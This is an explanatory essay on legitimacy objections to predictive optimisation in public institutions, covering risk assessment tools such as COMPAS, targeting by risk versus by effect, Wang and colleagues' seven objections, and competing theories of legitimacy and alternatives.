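# Legitimacy objections to decisions based on predictive optimisation in public institutions

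## What predictive optimisation is and why its legitimacy is disputed

Predictive optimisation means training a statistical model to predict, as accurately as possible, what will happen to a person, and then using the prediction to decide how to treat that person. American courts consult such predictions when deciding whether to jail or release someone awaiting trial. Schools use them to identify pupils who may drop out, and homelessness services use them to decide who gets housing first. In criminal justice, the prediction usually comes from a risk assessment instrument, a checklist or model that turns facts about a person into a score for the chance of an unwanted outcome, such as rearrest. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji et al., 2025) cites a 2019 count that found more than 60 per cent of the US population lived in a jurisdiction that used a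 risk assessment instrument before trial.

Much of the argument about these tools concerns their error rates and how the errors are distributed across racial groups. Some critics instead object that even a correct prediction is not a good enough reason for a public body to detain someone or investigate a family. Their objection concerns legitimacy, meaning whether a use of public power is justified to the people subject to it.

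### Three criteria and a blurred edge

The term "predictive optimisation" comes from *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023), which sets three criteria for it. The system must use machine learning, it must predict a future outcome, and someone must use the prediction to make a decision about the individual concerned. COMPAS, a commercial instrument that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, meets all three.

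Their counterexamples show what the definition excludes. Indiana automated its welfare eligibility rules, but people had written those rules by hand and the rules did not forecast anything. Automated essay grading for the TOEFL, an English-language test, uses machine learning and affects individuals, but the model imitates marks that human graders gave in the past rather than predicting a future outcome. PredPol, a program that forecast where crime would occur so that police could patrol there, sorted places, not people. A college would be doing predictive optimisation if it predicted each applicant's first-year grades and admitted those with the highest predictions, but not if it admitted everyone above a test score who had one extracurricular activity, trained a model to copy its admissions officers, or ranked high schools by how their pupils later performed.

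The definition excludes software that applies a hand-written rule because such software replaces the clerk, whereas predictive optimisation replaces the deliberation that produced the rule, since the data determine which facts count and how much. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that systems outside the definition are not necessarily acceptable. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness and machine learning, describes a case that involved no machine learning, in which an assessor had to record whether a disabled person had foot problems and entered that there were none because the person was an amputee.

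Many public tools are plain regressions, or checklists on which a clerk adds up points, which raises the question of whether a critique of machine learning applies to them. Wang and colleagues treat their category as an ideal type. They accept that some models are simple enough to resemble hand-coded rules and that some scores are only one of several factors a human official considers, and they hold that the criticism applies more strongly the closer a tool comes to the type. The textbook chapter defines the category more loosely. It includes "other statistical techniques", allows staff to apply the resulting rule by hand, and gives place-based policing as an example. On technique, the looser definition is probably more useful for the public sector. If a checklist's points come from a regression on past arrests, the rule was derived from data, even if a clerk can easily add up the score.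 If a committee chose the points by professional judgement, the objection that data displaced deliberation loses most of its force, but the objection to treating people according to a forecast still applies.

### From past cases to a decision

The United States, for example, profiles people who claim unemployment insurance and requires those with high scores to attend employment and training services. The construct, meaning the thing the institution cares about, is something like long and damaging unemployment. No database records that, so the developers chose a target variable, a recorded outcome that stands in for it. They used whether a claimant uses up the benefits (or how long the claimant stays on them). As a result, someone who stops claiming benefits to take a miserable job counts as a success.

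Next the developers assemble past cases. For each earlier claimant, they need the outcome and the covariates, which are the recorded facts the model will use as inputs. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) writes the covariates as $X$, the outcome as $Y$, and the model as a function $R(X) = E[Y \mid X]$, the average outcome among people with those covariates.

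Then they fit the model. Ordinary regression chooses the coefficients that best match the past cases, which is not the same as predicting new ones well. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, explain how machine learning improves on it. The method looks for the function $f$ that minimises

$$\sum_i (y_i - f(x_i))^2 + \lambda P(f),$$

where $P(f)$ is a penalty on functions that would swing too much from one sample to another, and $\lambda$ is the price of that instability. Developers find $\lambda$ by holding back part of the data and seeing which value predicts the held-back part best. Accuracy on new cases goes up, at a cost: the procedure gives no useful guarantee about the individual coefficients. A heavy weight on a covariate is therefore no evidence that changing the covariate would change the outcome.

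The fitted model produces a score, but the agency needs a yes-or-no decision, so it sets a threshold $t$ and labels a person high risk if $R(X) > t$. The choice of $t$ sometimes reflects a judgement about which errors are worse, but often it reflects the budget. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) models an agency that serves ranked categories from the top until its places run out. Everyone above the cut-off category gets a place, everyone below it gets nothing, and the $n$ people inside it have an equal chance at the remaining places. One more person in a higher category lowers the chance of each of those $n$ people by $1/n$. Two people with identical scores may therefore get different outcomes only because one of them applied in a busier month.

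The last step is the decision itself, which the model does not make. Liu and colleagues point out that the same pretrial predictions inform decisions about both detention and supervised release, which means an electronic monitor in one county and counselling in another. The law may also determine how closely officials must follow the score. Raji and colleagues mention a state statute that requires judges to follow the recommendation or record a reason for departing from it.

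### What institutions hope to gain

An agency that adopts such a tool usually already relies on written eligibility rules, officials' judgement, or both, and each of these methods has well-known faults.

Drawing on work by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang, Wang and colleagues describe how officials tend to write welfare rules. Starting from a vague shared sense of who deserves help, officials pick attributes that seem relevant, divide them into categories such as "in poverty", and join the categories with "and" and "or". They rarely test whether the resulting rules serve the goal, and organised groups can lobby to be included. Johnson and Zhang found housing authorities that ranked veterans above households with especially heavy rent burdens without stating why. Individual judgement costs more than rules, varies between officials, and doesn't require them to state a goal.

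Against that background, a model looks attractive because it treats identical inputs identically, is cheap to run, and can be checked for accuracy. The textbook chapter describes another merit that critics sometimes overlook, which is that policymakers must name a target to train a model, and so must state what they want to achieve. But anything else they value must fit into that one target or be left out. For example, a college that cares about need, leadership and unusual experience as well as grades can weigh them in a discussion, but can't easily combine them into a single column of data.

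Two points weaken the case for the model but don't defeat it. Wang and colleagues note that, across a range of tasks, well-designed formulas that a person can work out by hand are almost as accurate as machine learning. Agencies can also test their written rules, although such tests are slow and expensive. A fair comparison would therefore set the model against a good rule that has been honestly tested, but agencies seldom have one.

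### The umbrella and the rain dance

Kleinberg and colleagues give the best-known theoretical defence of deciding by prediction. They imagine two policymakers. One faces a drought and must decide whether to pay for a rain dance, so needs to know whether rain dances cause rain. The other sees clouds and must decide whether to carry an umbrella, so needs only a forecast. They call decisions of the umbrella kind prediction policy problems, and argue that economists, trained in causal questions, have neglected them.

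The algebra makes the distinction exact. Let $\pi(D, Y)$ be the payoff from decision $D$ when the outcome is $Y$. The gain from changing the decision is

$$\frac{d\pi}{dD} = \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial D}(Y) + \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial Y}\,\frac{\partial Y}{\partial D}.$$

The first term is the direct benefit of the decision, which depends on $Y$, so estimating it requires predicting $Y$. The second term contains $\partial Y / \partial D$, the effect of the decision on the outcome, and estimating that effect requires causal inference. Carrying an umbrella does not change the weather, so the second term is zero in that case.

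Kleinberg and colleagues' real example is hip and knee replacement, which is worthwhile only if the patient lives long enough to benefit. They trained a model on the claims records of 65,395 Medicare patients to predict death between one and twelve months after surgery. By their estimate, giving the operations of the riskiest tenth to other eligible patients would avert 10,512 futile operations a year and free 158 million dollars. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived the year. Wang and colleagues point to that last figure, nearly four wrong postponements for each futile operation averted, and object that the model ignores who would gain most from a new joint. Kleinberg and colleagues had already found that visits for joint pain, physiotherapy and injections did not vary significantly with predicted mortality, so high-risk patients did not seem to need the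 operation more. This finding weakens the objection but does not refute it, since earlier treatment is only a rough guide to what surgery would achieve.

The wider disagreement is over how many policy problems can be solved by prediction alone, without causal modelling. Kleinberg and colleagues list bail, health inspections and programmes for high-risk youth among their examples. Wang and colleagues report that they found no real problem in which the best intervention could be identified without causal modelling. In the case of bail, the two sides consider different effects. Jail stops a person from missing a court date by staying at home or committing a crime in the street, and no experiment is needed to establish this. On that view, prediction is enough to decide whom to detain. But Wang and colleagues cite evidence that higher bail can make later reoffending more likely, and if those later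 crimes count, the decision affects the outcome being predicted. If the court orders supervised release instead, the effect is uncertain from the start. Whether prediction is enough therefore depends on which decision the agency bases on it and how far ahead the agency looks.

### Targeting by risk and targeting by effect

Statisticians handle such questions with potential outcomes. Each person has one outcome that would follow without the intervention, $Y(0)$, and another that would follow with it, $Y(1)$. The treatment effect is the difference between them. Only one of the two happens, so researchers can't observe the effect for a single person and have to estimate it by comparing groups.

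Let $Y = 1$ stand for the bad outcome, so the improvement from treatment is $Y(0) - Y(1)$. An agency with limited help to give can follow either of two rules.

**Targeting by risk:** treat if $E[Y(0) \mid X] > t$.

**Targeting by effect:** treat if $E[Y(0) - Y(1) \mid X] > t$.

Suppose that the agency has 100 places. One group of 100 people each have a 60 per cent risk, which help would lower to 55 per cent. Another 100 people each have a 40 per cent risk, which help would lower to 20 per cent.

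| Who gets the 100 places | Bad outcomes, 60 per cent group | Bad outcomes, 40 per cent group | Total | Prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60 | 40 | 100 | 0 |
| The 60 per cent group (by risk) | 55 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| The 40 per cent group (by effect) | 60 | 20 | 80 | 20 |

The risk figures in this example are exactly right for both groups. Targeting by risk still loses three quarters of the good that the places could do, because the model estimates need and the agency has used it as if it estimated benefit.

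If the intervention removes the risk altogether, or cuts everyone's risk by the same proportion, the people at highest risk also gain most, so both rules choose the same people. How often this happens is an empirical question. It did not happen in the unemployment programme. Liu and colleagues recount a 2003 study by Black and colleagues, whose model predicted time on benefits better than earlier models in other states, but predicted time on benefits was largely unrelated to how much the services helped.

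*Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) examines five randomised trials: grants to very poor families in India, job training, small classes in Tennessee kindergartens, acupuncture for headaches, and a licorice solution against sore throats after surgery. In most of them, people at higher risk benefited more on average, but risk left much of the variation in benefit unexplained. Targeting people by how much they were expected to benefit did substantially better than targeting by risk when the estimates of benefit were good. To simulate good estimates, Sharma and Wilder gave their model part of the outcome data in advance, which no agency can do, and the data from most of the trials were too limited to support such estimates. Their result shows how much knowing the effects would help, but agencies mostly lack that knowledge.

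This partly explains why risk is the usual choice. An agency can estimate risk from records it already holds, but to estimate effects it needs a randomised trial or past decisions that were as good as random given the covariates. Past decisions rarely meet that condition. A judge may, for example, react to a defendant's manner in court, which the data don't record. Even risk is harder to estimate than one would expect from the formula alone. Most tools predict $Y$ from pooled records that include people who got help, so they may understate the risk those people would face without it.

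There is also a moral argument for targeting by risk, since the people in the 60 per cent group are worse off and many would say that help should go first to the worst-off. In the example, that view favours them only if preventing one bad outcome in their group counts for more than four times as much as preventing one in the other. Sharma and Wilder found that, with reliable estimates, targeting by effect usually still did better than targeting by risk, even under welfare measures that gave extra weight to people at high risk. An agency may still put the worst-off first, but it should then say so and defend the choice, which is hard to do if the choice was built into software without the agency being told.

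### Legitimacy, and what it is not

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes two senses of legitimacy. In the descriptive sense, which goes back to Max Weber, an authority is legitimate if the people under it believe in its right to rule. In the normative sense, it is legitimate if its power meets a standard of justification. Abiri's *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) uses the descriptive sense and warns that a system can perform well and still provoke a crisis because the public does not recognise anyone's right to run it. Lazar's *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) uses the normative sense. The case against predictive optimisation is mainly normative, so it would still hold even if every defendant were content with the score predicting their behaviour.

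Legitimacy differs from accuracy, and some laws already recognise this. The textbook chapter reports that many US states restrict car insurers from counting a death in the family against a customer. Such a death may well predict claims, but legislators thought it wrong to charge people for it.

Legitimacy is also different from fairness between groups. Developers can equalise the error rates of facial analysis across races, but this does not address the objection that the police should not have the technology at all. The chapter therefore considers legitimacy first, because arguing about how to distribute errors justly within an unjust practice may only help to sustain it.

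Legality is closer to legitimacy but is also distinct from it, because a statute can make a tool lawful without making its use justified. Abiri ties the legitimacy of agencies to the practices of administrative law, such as giving reasons, consulting the public and keeping a record that a court can review. An agency with full legal authority to buy a model can still weaken those practices, for instance if its rules change when the vendor retrains the model rather than after public comment.

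Joseph Raz's account of authority, which leans towards treating good results as enough for legitimacy, fits risk scores badly. On this account, an authority is justified if people do better, by the reasons that already apply to them, when they follow its directives than when they decide for themselves. That suits a doctor or a weather service, but a defendant held in jail on a high score is not following anyone's advice. John Rawls's account fits the case better because it treats legitimacy as a question of what justifies coercion. Lazar argues that power over others needs more than good aims, because the right body must also exercise it, by proper procedures, and members of the community must be able to work out that this is so. He notes that COMPAS is a trade secret, and that the head of the company selling it, who has no mandate from voters, could alter bail decisions in dozens of jurisdictions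 by telling engineers to prefer one definition of fairness to another.

These objections apply more strongly to public bodies than to most firms. A job applicant rejected by one employer's model can apply to another employer, who may use different criteria, but a defendant facing detention before trial has only one court. The textbook chapter connects this monopoly to the American legal requirement that government decisions have a rational basis, from which private companies are largely exempt. Public tools also tend to impose burdens as well as provide opportunities, and Moon and Guha observe that agencies often apply them to the most vulnerable people in society. The difference between public bodies and firms is still one of degree, because applicants have little more choice than defendants do when every university requires the same private company's exam.

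Wang and colleagues set a minimum standard for legitimacy without committing to a particular theory of it. A tool must at least deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that its developers promised, because the public accepted it on the strength of those promises. Their seven objections, which range from the gap between prediction and intervention to the ways people game a score, are meant to show that tools of this type fail to meet even this standard.

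## The general case against predictive optimisation

Critics of automated decisions tend either to attack one tool at a time or to attack automation as a whole. Wang and colleagues think that critics who go tool by tool end up chasing each new product after its release, while a general attack is too broad to stop any particular one. They argue against a category instead, and their argument runs as follows:

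1. Developers promise that these tools are accurate, fair and efficient, and the public has gone along with the tools for that reason.
2. An institution may exercise power through such a tool only if the tool delivers at least what its developers promised.
3. Seven shortcomings each undermine one or more of the promises.
4. The shortcomings arise from steps that every developer must take, and all seven appear in each of eight very different tools.
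5. Technical repairs either fail to remove the shortcomings or give up what made the tools attractive.
6. New tools will therefore probably break the promises too, and institutions should presume them illegitimate until whoever deploys them shows otherwise.

The argument deliberately leaves out objections to the institutions themselves, such as the case for ending pretrial detention. An official who runs a bail office can dismiss those objections as outside their responsibility, but would find it harder to dismiss the complaint that a tool doesn't do what its vendor promised.

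### The evidence from eight tools

Wang and colleagues began with 387 reports, articles and web pages. They read the top 100 results for "algorithm" in the *New York Times*, a page of results from an international technology news site, papers from a large machine learning conference, and descriptions of contests and datasets on Kaggle, a site for modelling competitions. They found 47 possible applications of predictive optimisation and chose eight that were widespread, had serious consequences, were still in use, and had enough documentation to examine.

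They then looked for evidence of each objection in each tool, 56 combinations in all. They called the evidence concrete if earlier research had shown that flaw in that tool, and partial if the research concerned a closely related tool or if they had to rely on their own analysis. They found concrete or partial evidence for all 56.

| Tool | What the model predicts | What the user decides | Concrete | Partial |
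|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Rearrest within two years, or missing court | Release or bail amount | 6 | 1 |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Foster care placement or repeated referral within two years | Whether to investigate a family | 6 | 1 |
| HireVue | Measures of success in a job | Whom to interview or hire | 3 | 4 |
| EAB Navigate | Continued enrolment or graduation | Which students to offer help | 2 | 5 |
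| Upstart | Repayment or future salary | Whether to lend, and at what rate | 1 | 6 |
| Facebook suicide prediction | Whether reviewers judged someone at high risk | Whether to request a welfare check | 2 | 5 |
| Optum ImpactPro | Healthcare costs | Who enters a programme of extra care | 2 | 5 |
| Velogica | Death or a lapsed policy | Whether to insure a life, and at what rate | 0 | 7 |

### How the tools go wrong

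Wang and colleagues introduce their objections with an invented state, West Dakota, which abolishes its minimum driving age. Anyone can get a licence if they pass a driving test and a model rates them as unlikely to crash in the next year. The state expects 15 per cent fewer accidents among teenagers, even with 10 per cent more of them driving. But accidents are rare, so the developers train the model on speeding violations, using data that include nobody under 16. Wealth and neighbourhood predict risk, so families who can afford it move house. Teenagers who pass believe they are safe and drive less carefully, while those who fail can appeal but can't find out why they failed. Wang and colleagues think that most real applications are no better, and that people overlook this because they are used to such applications. Since they designed West Dakota to go wrong, though, their argument depends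 on the real cases.

The first objection is that targeting people by risk can fail even when the risk scores are right, because predicting an outcome is different from knowing how to change it. One student may be likely to leave college because of a planned move to another city, and another because of poor grades. Tutoring could help only the student with poor grades, but a dropout score doesn't distinguish between them. Prediction also steers institutions towards certain interventions. A forecast that a defendant will miss court easily leads to detention, when a reminder of the date might be enough. Wang and colleagues cite a study which found that reminders reduce missed appearances. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises a mathematical model by Lydia Liu, Solon Barocas, Jon Kleinberg and Karen Levy, who found that predicting outcomes alone rarely leads to the most effective action.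 Kleinberg had earlier co-written the umbrella argument for deciding by prediction.

Optum ImpactPro illustrates a mismatch between the target and the construct. Health systems use it to find patients who need extra care, but the model predicts what patients will cost. Black patients tend to receive less care for the same illness, so they cost less and the model underestimates their needs. Predicting cost more accurately would not fix this. Social scientists often use imperfect proxies too, but mostly to study averages, whereas here each error affects a particular patient. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* raises the less charitable possibility that the health system simply wanted to cut costs, in which case the target matched the goal and the objection is to the goal itself.

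Models also learn from people who differ from those they later score. The developers of the Ohio Risk Assessment System built and tested it on a small sample of Ohio defendants, but courts across the United States now use it. Upstart can observe repayment only by people who received a loan, so it has no direct evidence about applicants whom lenders turned away. This also makes its model hard to test, because nobody knows whether the rejected applicants would have repaid.

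Errors fall unevenly on different groups, and when base rates differ, a calibrated model generally can't give every group the same false positive rate. Wang and colleagues treat such gaps as symptoms of injustices that adjusting the model can't fix. At the University of Massachusetts Amherst, for example, EAB Navigate labelled Black men high risk 3.9 times as often as white men. Adjusting the scores to equalise these rates would not change whatever makes some students more likely to leave. Wang and colleagues do acknowledge that a formal model can make discrimination easier to see.

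Some decisions will be wrong, so people need a way to contest them. This requires an explanation of the score, access to the data behind it, and staff who can review and correct the result. All of this costs money, and saving staff time was one of the main reasons to buy the tool. None of the eight tools seemed to offer an adequate way to contest decisions. Upstart lets rejected applicants correct their documents, but it doesn't reveal its model, which uses more than 1,600 data points about each customer. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) describes vendors who promise full automation and then, when errors come to light, point to fine print requiring a human to make the final decision.

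The last mechanism is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A proposal to rank kidney patients by how long they were expected to live after a transplant failed partly because it would have weakened patients' incentive to look after their kidneys. Those whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have had a better chance of a transplant. Institutions also game predictions. Mount St. Mary's, a college, used them to push out students who seemed likely to leave, so that its graduation rate would stay high. This objection is in tension with the demand for contestability, because the more an agency reveals about a score, the easier it is both to challenge and to game.

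### Limits to predicting a life

The remaining objection is that social outcomes are hard to predict by any method. Some crimes happen because an opportunity came up that afternoon, and no record from the previous year could have contained it.

Researchers often measure accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who has the outcome than to one who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. According to the textbook chapter, typical deployed models score between 0.7 and 0.8, so even the better ones rank about one in five such pairs wrongly. Performance in use can be much worse than the developer's figures. Epic, a large American health software company, claimed an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for a tool that predicted sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals installed it before a 2021 study measured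 an AUC of 0.63, and Epic later stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version.

The best-known test of these limits is the Fragile Families Challenge, which reported its results in 2020. Its organisers gave research teams thousands of facts about each child from a long-running survey and asked them to predict outcomes such as school grades. Zezulka and Genin (2025) note in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* that none of 160 modelling approaches achieved high accuracy, and that all made errors on the same subset of families. Wang and colleagues add that complex models did about as well as simple linear ones with a few variables. If many different methods fail on the same families, the survey probably lacks the information needed to predict their outcomes, and a better method applied to the same data would not help much.

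The Challenge is several years old, and it doesn't settle what newer models could do with richer data, such as the linked tax, health and employment records that some governments hold. Technical progress is therefore more likely to weaken the objection about the limits to prediction than any of the others. Better predictions would also reduce the number of errors that can fall unevenly on different groups. But they would not show whom an agency's help benefits, and arrest records would still measure arrests rather than crime.

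The reasons for poor accuracy matter too. Wang and colleagues cite Hardt and Kim, who found that in many domains models hardly outperform a baseline that uses only a person's circumstances, not their choices. In such cases the score mostly reflects the person's background. They also cite Lum and colleagues, who found that predictions of missed court dates are so uncertain that defendants with the same true risk can land in very different risk groups.

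How accurate a model must be depends heavily on the decision, so no general threshold applies. The textbook chapter observes that even a small improvement on current practice might spare some children foster care, although that is little comfort to a family that the model misclassifies. Narayanan describes a survey in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. The answers implied that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify detention, and Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool can identify people who pose such a risk. A model accurate enough for deciding whom to offer tutoring could therefore be far too inaccurate for deciding whom to jail.

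### From broken promises to illegitimacy

Even if all seven objections hold, they do not by themselves show that a disappointing tool is illegitimate. Wang and colleagues add an argument from honesty, that officials who rely on a tool that does not do what its developers promised are misleading the public and exceeding the power it entrusted to them. Meeting those promises is necessary for legitimacy but not sufficient. The agency might still, for example, have in effect let a private vendor make policy.

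Because the standard depends on what an agency promises, a county that told residents its tool was only slightly better than guessing would meet it, while a county that oversold a better tool would not. The standard works well against exaggerated marketing, but critics need a separate account of how good a tool must be if they object to one whose agency makes only modest, honest claims.

Civil society groups currently have to show that each tool causes harm. Wang and colleagues want to shift the burden of proof to developers and agencies, who would have to answer all seven objections before deployment, and stop if they couldn't. They don't regard this as radical, because they think power over other people always needs justification. How much justification is needed depends on the stakes. A travel agency that uses predictions to target holiday advertisements is doing predictive optimisation,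 but hardly needs to defend it.

Wang and colleagues changed how they state their thesis. In the abstract of their February 2023 draft, they call predictive optimisation "presumptively illegitimate". In the abstract of the 2024 published version, they write instead that their concerns "cause it to fail on its own terms", and where they had questioned the legitimacy of deploying the tools, they ask whether the tools "should be deployed". The change is smaller than it looks, because they already used both descriptions in the draft, the title still mentions legitimacy, and their project website still describes the tools as illegitimate by default. But the two claims need different support. A good trial could show whether a tool fails on its own terms, since that depends on its performance. Calling the tool illegitimate also requires a premise about what justifies power, which they defend only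 briefly in the draft. Someone who rejects that premise can still accept that the tools underperform, and may think this is reason enough for a court not to buy one.

To put the burden into practice, Wang and colleagues wrote a rubric of 27 questions, with two to five for each objection, based on common ways the tools fail. Campaigners can use it to challenge a deployment, and developers to test their own plans. But answering the questions could become a formality. Narayanan says this has already happened with audits for bias, which hiring software companies use for publicity while avoiding scrutiny of whether their products work. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *Legitimacy practices, algorithms, and the new bureaucratic quantification*, similarly complain that research on government algorithms neglects how legitimacy is "performed and negotiated". A completed rubric could easily become part of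 such a performance unless someone outside the agency has the power to reject the answers.

### What could replace the tools

Wang and colleagues propose four alternatives and admit that none is easy. The least disruptive is to repair the tool, for instance by estimating the effects of decisions or replacing a complex model with a simple one that people can understand. Each repair moves the tool a little further from predictive optimisation.

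A more ambitious course is to change the institution. Companies buy hiring software because they have hundreds of applicants for each post and no good way to choose among them, and removing the software would not solve that problem. Where a public service is scarce, the agency could expand it. Narayanan cites work by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that, under certain conditions, an agency does more good by spending money on extra places than on a better model for allocating the existing ones.

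If scarcity is unavoidable, an institution could use a partial lottery, choosing at random among everyone who meets a minimum standard. This would acknowledge how little the institution can know. Partial lotteries suit university places or research grants, but not bail, where two defendants in the same position have a strong claim to the same treatment.

The last option is to return to categories, perhaps using predictions to help define them. Wang and colleagues give the example of early COVID-19 vaccine distribution in the United States. Officials gave priority to older people because they faced the greatest danger, to essential workers because they kept the economy running, and to health workers partly in recognition of the risks they had taken. The public could understand and debate these reasons, and people could roughly work out when their turn would come. But even a defensible set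 of categories might save far fewer lives than another policy would. According to a 2021 study cited by Narayanan, vaccinating the most socially active people first would have saved vastly more lives than vaccinating the oldest first. He doesn't endorse that policy, which would reward risky behaviour and neglect a duty to the frail.

### Theories that ask for more than results

*What is legitimate decision support?* (Meinard and Tsoukiàs, 2022) distinguishes substantive theories of legitimacy, which judge a decision by its results, from procedural theories, which judge it by how people made it. Wang and colleagues' minimum condition is mainly substantive because it concerns whether a tool delivers the promised results. Other writers set conditions that a tool could fail even if it performed exactly as advertised.

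The textbook chapter by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan shares two authors with Wang and colleagues' paper but starts from arbitrariness. Following Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, it distinguishes inconsistent decisions from decisions that consistently follow a rule with no good justification. Predictive optimisation seems to avoid both faults, because it applies one rule to everyone and includes a criterion only if it helps predict the target.

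The chapter's example of a running coach shows why predictive accuracy may not be enough. Suppose the only supplier of running shoes makes small sizes in red and large sizes in blue, and runners with bigger feet are faster. Shoe colour will then predict speed, even for new runners, as long as the supplier keeps the same colours. Many people would still think it foolish to pick a team by shoe colour, because colour has no effect on speed. They might also object to a criterion that a person can't change or isn't responsible for. Developers test accuracy on new cases, which doesn't address either objection.

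Lazar's publicity requirement holds that people must be able to check the legitimacy of those who govern them, and he argues that the powerful can meet it only by explaining their decisions. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) summarises his view as requiring an explanation to the community as a whole, not just to the person affected. Besides the decision rule, the explanation must show that the training data were appropriate evidence, that the process is robust, and that the system can make the right decisions for the right reasons. A court would not meet this standard by sending a defendant a letter listing the facts that raised a score, because the public still couldn't judge whether the court should have been using the score.

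Zezulka and Genin ask whether predictions can serve as public reasons, which people with different values can all accept as a basis for discussion. They imagine an employment office with too few training places. Some officials want to deny places to high-risk workers because they think those workers will stay unemployed whatever the office does. Others want to put the same workers first because they are the worst off. A "high-risk" score doesn't settle the disagreement, because it could mean that a worker will struggle unless the office helps, or that the worker will struggle anyway.

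The ambiguity comes from the data. If $D$ is 1 for people who received training and 0 for everyone else, the outcome that the model learns to predict is

$$Y = Y(1)\,D + Y(0)\,(1 - D),$$

a mixture of results with and without training that depends on whom the office happened to train in the past. Zezulka and Genin would report estimates of both $Y(0)$ and $Y(1)$ for each person. In Swiss records, they found that training tended to help high-risk workers more, so the doves' policy would narrow the gap between men and women without raising long-term unemployment overall. On those estimates, the hawks had no reason to object.

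This is stricter than targeting by effect. A list of the hundred people whom training would help most is useful to an official who already accepts that goal, but it doesn't show a colleague how much worse off the next person on the list would be. With both estimates, officials can discuss the trade-off. As with targeting by effect, it is difficult to get good estimates from past decisions, and Zezulka and Genin accept that analysts must defend the necessary assumptions case by case.

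Tafani, in *Do AI Systems Have Politics?*, goes furthest and calls for a ban. She argues that predicting people's behaviour the way one predicts when milk will go bad treats them as things rather than as persons who can decide for themselves. She also argues that people lose equality before the law if their rights depend on their economic, social or health circumstances. In her view, both problems follow from the purpose of the systems, so no redesign could make the systems acceptable.

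Tafani overstates her empirical case when she writes that the systems simply don't work. An AUC of 0.7 is well above guessing, even if it's a poor basis for jailing someone. Her moral argument doesn't depend on that claim and would apply equally to a perfectly accurate tool, but it may apply too broadly. Unlike a prediction about milk, a score of 40 per cent leaves open what the person will do, and detaining someone on a judge's hunch about future crime denies their agency at least as much as detaining them on a statistical score. The argument seems strongest against preventive detention itself, however the prediction is made. Narayanan notes that the legitimacy of detaining people for future crimes has long been disputed.

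### How far the evidence supports the general claim

Wang and colleagues chose their eight tools because they were consequential and well documented, not at random. Journalists and researchers have often already criticised well-documented tools, and a search for "algorithm" in a newspaper is likely to find scandals. The sample therefore can't show what proportion of all such tools have these flaws. They would answer that their general claim rests mainly on the steps of building a model, which are the same everywhere, and that the eight cases only test it.

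That answer creates another difficulty, because if every target differs somewhat from its construct, as they maintain, evidence of mismatch in all eight cases was almost guaranteed. The table records that a flaw exists but not how large it is, and the size determines whether the tool fails to do what was promised. A slight mismatch in a dropout score would count the same as a serious one in a measure of crime.

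The partial evidence, which makes up 34 of the 56 combinations, is also uneven. Wang and colleagues insist that partial doesn't mean weak, since it often reflects secrecy by the company or a lack of research. But some entries give little support to the objection they are listed under. For EAB Navigate, the evidence of limits to prediction is that the developers never asked students what level of accuracy would be acceptable, which has no bearing on how accurate the tool is. For Facebook, the evidence of unequal performance is that the company released no data and that other studies had found bias in similar language technology. Such gaps are a good reason to make the deployer produce evidence, but they don't show that the tool fails.

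The case is stronger for public institutions than these totals suggest. There is concrete evidence in 12 of the 14 combinations involving COMPAS, which courts use, and the Allegheny tool, which a county agency uses. For the other six tools, all sold or run by private companies and mostly used by private companies, there is concrete evidence in only 10 of 42. Researchers have studied the two public tools much more closely, so the difference doesn't prove that those tools are worse. But the general argument is best supported where the state's power is greatest.

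### The comparison with judges and rules

Human decision-makers might fail the same tests. A judge who sets bail also has to guess what a defendant will do, never learns what detained defendants would have done if released, and may treat groups differently. In a 2018 paper that Narayanan discusses, Jon Kleinberg and co-authors compared judges' decisions with machine predictions. In their simulations, using the predictions could cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without more crime, and could reduce racial disparities at the same time. The results don't come from a court that adopted the policy, but they count against assuming that judges do better.

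The textbook chapter rejects the comparison between a predictive model and a single human mind. Admissions, credit and hiring decisions usually come from organisations with written procedures, because people recognised long ago that individual judgement is inconsistent and hard to explain. Requirements to give reasons and hear appeals exist to make up for those faults. A model that replaces the organisation's rule-making should therefore meet the same requirements, and its defenders can't excuse it by saying that humans are black boxes too. This reply is weaker where hearings are rushed and appeals rarely succeed, because the protections that the model would displace may offer little in practice.

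In *What is the Bureaucratic Counterfactual?*, Johnson and Zhang (2022) compare predictive algorithms with the method an agency would otherwise use. In American social policy, that is usually a set of written rules based on categories such as age, income and disability. The comparison covers whether the basis for priority is formal, what part power plays, and whether people choose the rules by hand or derive them from a predictive model. Johnson and Zhang conclude that researchers have paid too little attention to the drawbacks of categories and to the potential of predictive algorithms to narrow inequalities. Speaking to Georgetown's McCourt School of Public Policy, Johnson also acknowledged that categories have the advantage of letting several views of who deserves help count at once.

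Wang and colleagues reply that agencies can test their categories and use predictions to improve them. They also concede that a flawed tool may be legitimate if every alternative, including switching it off, would cause other serious harm. This makes their presumption comparative, so showing that a tool has seven shortcomings isn't enough if the waiting list it replaced had worse ones.

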